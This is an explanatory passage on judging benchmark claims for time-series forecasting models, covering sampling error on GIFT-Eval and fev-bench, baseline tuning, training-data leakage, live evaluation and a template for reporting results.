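*fev-bench* resamples its 100 tasks in this way and gives intervals only for pairs of models. A model is securely first if the lower end of its win-rate interval is above 50% against every rival. Some developers report such results modestly. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) introduces a model that has the highest overall win rates in the paper's comparison on *fev-bench*, but describes it as comparable to Chronos-2 and one version of Toto 2.0, and as consistently better only than the other models.

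Tasks also need to be reasonably independent. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks but only 55 datasets, because it reuses some datasets at several horizons. Resampling the datasets instead of the tasks would give a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

### A lead of 0.003

In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Timestral, a family of four forecasting models. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) ranks the largest, with 209 million parameters, first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, TIME and *fev-bench*, but its text gives no sampling error for these results. Le Fil IA's *Mistral AI lance Timestral, une famille de modèles de prévision* (2026), an automated news summary, reports a relative MASE on GIFT-Eval of 0.658 for Timestral and 0.661 for the runner-up, t0-gamma.

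The lead is 0.003, or about 0.5% of the error. For it to be significant over 97 independent tasks, the ratio of the two models' errors would need a standard deviation across tasks of no more than about 2.3%. Models from two companies probably differ by more than that on most datasets. If the standard deviation were 10%, the confidence interval would run from Timestral being about 2.4% better to 1.5% worse. To pass a sign test, a model needs to beat its rival on about 59 of the 97 tasks.

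Anyone with both models' scores on each task could settle the question in minutes, but the two averages aren't enough. Until someone does, it is fair to describe Timestral and t0-gamma as level on GIFT-Eval. Timestral's 123-million-parameter version scores 0.659, within 0.2% of the largest version's score, and takes three quarters of the time.

The evidence is better on *fev-bench*. Timestral's skill score is 50.39% and that of Google's TimesFM-3 is 48.99%, so Timestral's error is 2.7% lower. Google Research had announced first place on the same three benchmarks in *TimesFM-3* before Timestral. Two weeks after Timestral's release, the software company H2O.ai announced a model with a higher skill score, 50.8%, and the top win rate (Mitchell, 2026, *H2O.ai launches TimeH2O-v1 forecasting model, tops fev-bench*).

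Which model ranks first also depends on which entries are compared. Mistral counts 83 pretrained GIFT-Eval entries as comparable. *TW3Cast* (Rochet, 2026) describes a system that ranked third among 130 entries in September, behind two that use AI agents to choose or generate forecasts. The system's average rank was 19.4, which would change if more entries joined, even if the forecasts stayed the same.

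A user's own data can matter much more than a model's lead. *Mistral's Timestral is #1 by 0.003 MASE* (slabb, 2026) tests Timestral on simulated data and recent Paris weather. With one summer of history, the largest model did worse than repeating yesterday's value. With three years, the largest model beat every alternative by a third, and a 20 MB model file did as well as an 837 MB one. The trial was small, but the amount of history changed the result by far more than the 0.5% lead.

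### Check the baselines

Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, advises asking first how the developers implemented and tuned the statistical baselines. Citing a 2024 review by Christoph Bergmeir, he says papers often compare new models with under-tuned classical methods, or with individual methods that work best when combined. He also recommends a rolling-origin test on the organisation's own data and a comparison of total costs. A model that leads a MASE table by a small margin but takes ten times as long to run may be the wrong choice.

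Some unfair comparisons are easy to spot. Hewamalage and colleagues describe researchers who train their own model on absolute error and its competitors on squared error, then score every model on absolute error. This handicaps the competitors on skewed data. Other researchers use non-seasonal baselines on seasonal data.

*TempusBench* (Goktas, Riaño-Briceño et al., 2026) uses the same procedure to tune every method that has settings. The procedure splits the past into rolling windows and picks the settings with the lowest absolute error. With this tuning, how well the classical methods do depends on the task. On single series without extra inputs, Meta's curve-fitting method Prophet won 35% of its comparisons on absolute error and TimesFM-2.5 won 73%. On tasks with extra inputs, such as known future events, Prophet won 64% and TimesFM-2.5 won 65%.

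Even when all methods are tuned equally, a software fault can distort the comparison. In the single-series results, the Theta method won 22% of comparisons and the seasonal naive forecast won 29%, although Theta did well in the M3 competition. The foundation model Sundial won only 3%, but on GIFT-Eval its error is a quarter lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. The data differ, but results this far apart suggest a fault in how the test ran Theta and Sundial. Before crediting a new model with a win, it is worth checking that familiar methods score about the same as they do elsewhere.

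### Keep the answers out of the training data

Hyndman's other main concern is leakage. He cites *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, which examined 401 datasets used across 22 models and found that only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Leakage can also be indirect. For example, a model trained on one country's shop sales through the COVID-19 pandemic has learned something about another country's sales in the same months.

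Static benchmarks rely on developers to declare what data they trained on. *fev-bench* asks for a declaration for every model and task, and describes this as the only practical option for a public benchmark, because nobody can yet reliably detect whether a model was trained on a given series.

LiveHouse-TS collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, so no one has to trust that a model hasn't trained on the test values. It gathers new observations from public sources such as weather services, river gauges and bike-share systems, asks each model for a forecast, and scores it once the values arrive. A model that joins in July gets no score for June, because it might have trained on June's values. To compare models that joined at different times, the organisers use daily, weekly and monthly tables, or rank each pair on the forecasts that both made. A model may still have trained on a series'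 older values.

On three static benchmarks, Chronos-2 ranked first of eight models by CRPS. In the LiveHouse-TS live test for June 2026, Moirai 2.0 and Toto 1.0 led and Chronos-2 was near the bottom. The organisers attribute this reversal largely to how the models cope with changing data. That seems premature, because the result covers one month and 10 datasets, and first place moved among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS in four later weekly tables. The reversal is also suspiciously large. TimesFM-2.5 won 79% of its comparisons on squared error but only 26% on CRPS, less than ARIMA's 30%. LiveHouse-TS treats a point forecast without quantiles as a distribution with no spread. This would produce such a gap if a model's quantiles had failed to reach the scoring software.

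### A reporting template

Suppose the sandwich shop tests A and B for 250 working days, sales on different days are unrelated, and the scores come out as expected. Its report could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Announced before the test | CRPS decides the winner |
| Test | One forecast each evening for the next day, 250 days, no outcome known in advance |
| Target summary | The median of each distribution, scored by absolute error |
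| Zeros | No open day without sales; closed days left out for both forecasters |
| Baseline | Yesterday's sales, with a spread based on its past errors: CRPS 11.3, absolute error 16.0 |
| Main result | CRPS 7.0 for A and 8.0 for B; difference 0.97, 95% interval 0.24 to 1.70 |
| Point score | Absolute error 8.0 for A and 11.3 for B; difference 3.3, 95% interval 2.3 to 4.3 |
| Calibration | 80% intervals held 20% of outcomes for A and 80% for B, each ±5 points; PCE 0.17 and 0.02, where chance alone gives about 0.02 |
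| Horizon | One day ahead; a longer forecast needs a row for each horizon |

A shop with several products would also report how it combined their scores and how many products each forecaster scored worse than the baseline on. If it reports sMAPE, it should give the formula and the rule for cases where the forecast and outcome are both zero. Results by horizon matter because one forecaster may beat another in the first week and do worse in the fourth, and an average over the month would hide this.

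The metrics disagree on A and B, but A wins because the shop announced CRPS as the main score in advance and A's lead is larger than its sampling error. The paragraph that reports this result should also say that A's intervals are far too narrow and what the user should do about it: "A had the better distribution forecasts overall. Its intervals contained only 20% of outcomes, so they should be widened before use. Until then, B is the better choice for orders based on the 0.9 quantile." If the shop needs the forecast only for those orders, it can announce pinball loss as the main score of another test, but it shouldn't change the winner of this one.

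Averaging the metrics into a single index hides where they disagree, and the weights are arbitrary. Picking the metric after seeing the results is worse, because with five scores and two similar forecasters, each forecaster will often come out ahead on at least one.

Sometimes the metrics only appear to disagree. If P leads on CRPS and Q leads on absolute error, but each lead is smaller than its sampling error, the report should call both results ties. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a small lead well. In this contest on yes/no and numerical questions about future events, professional forecasters led a team of AI systems by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935, and Wilson writes that the sample doesn't give enough evidence to confirm that the professionals were ahead.
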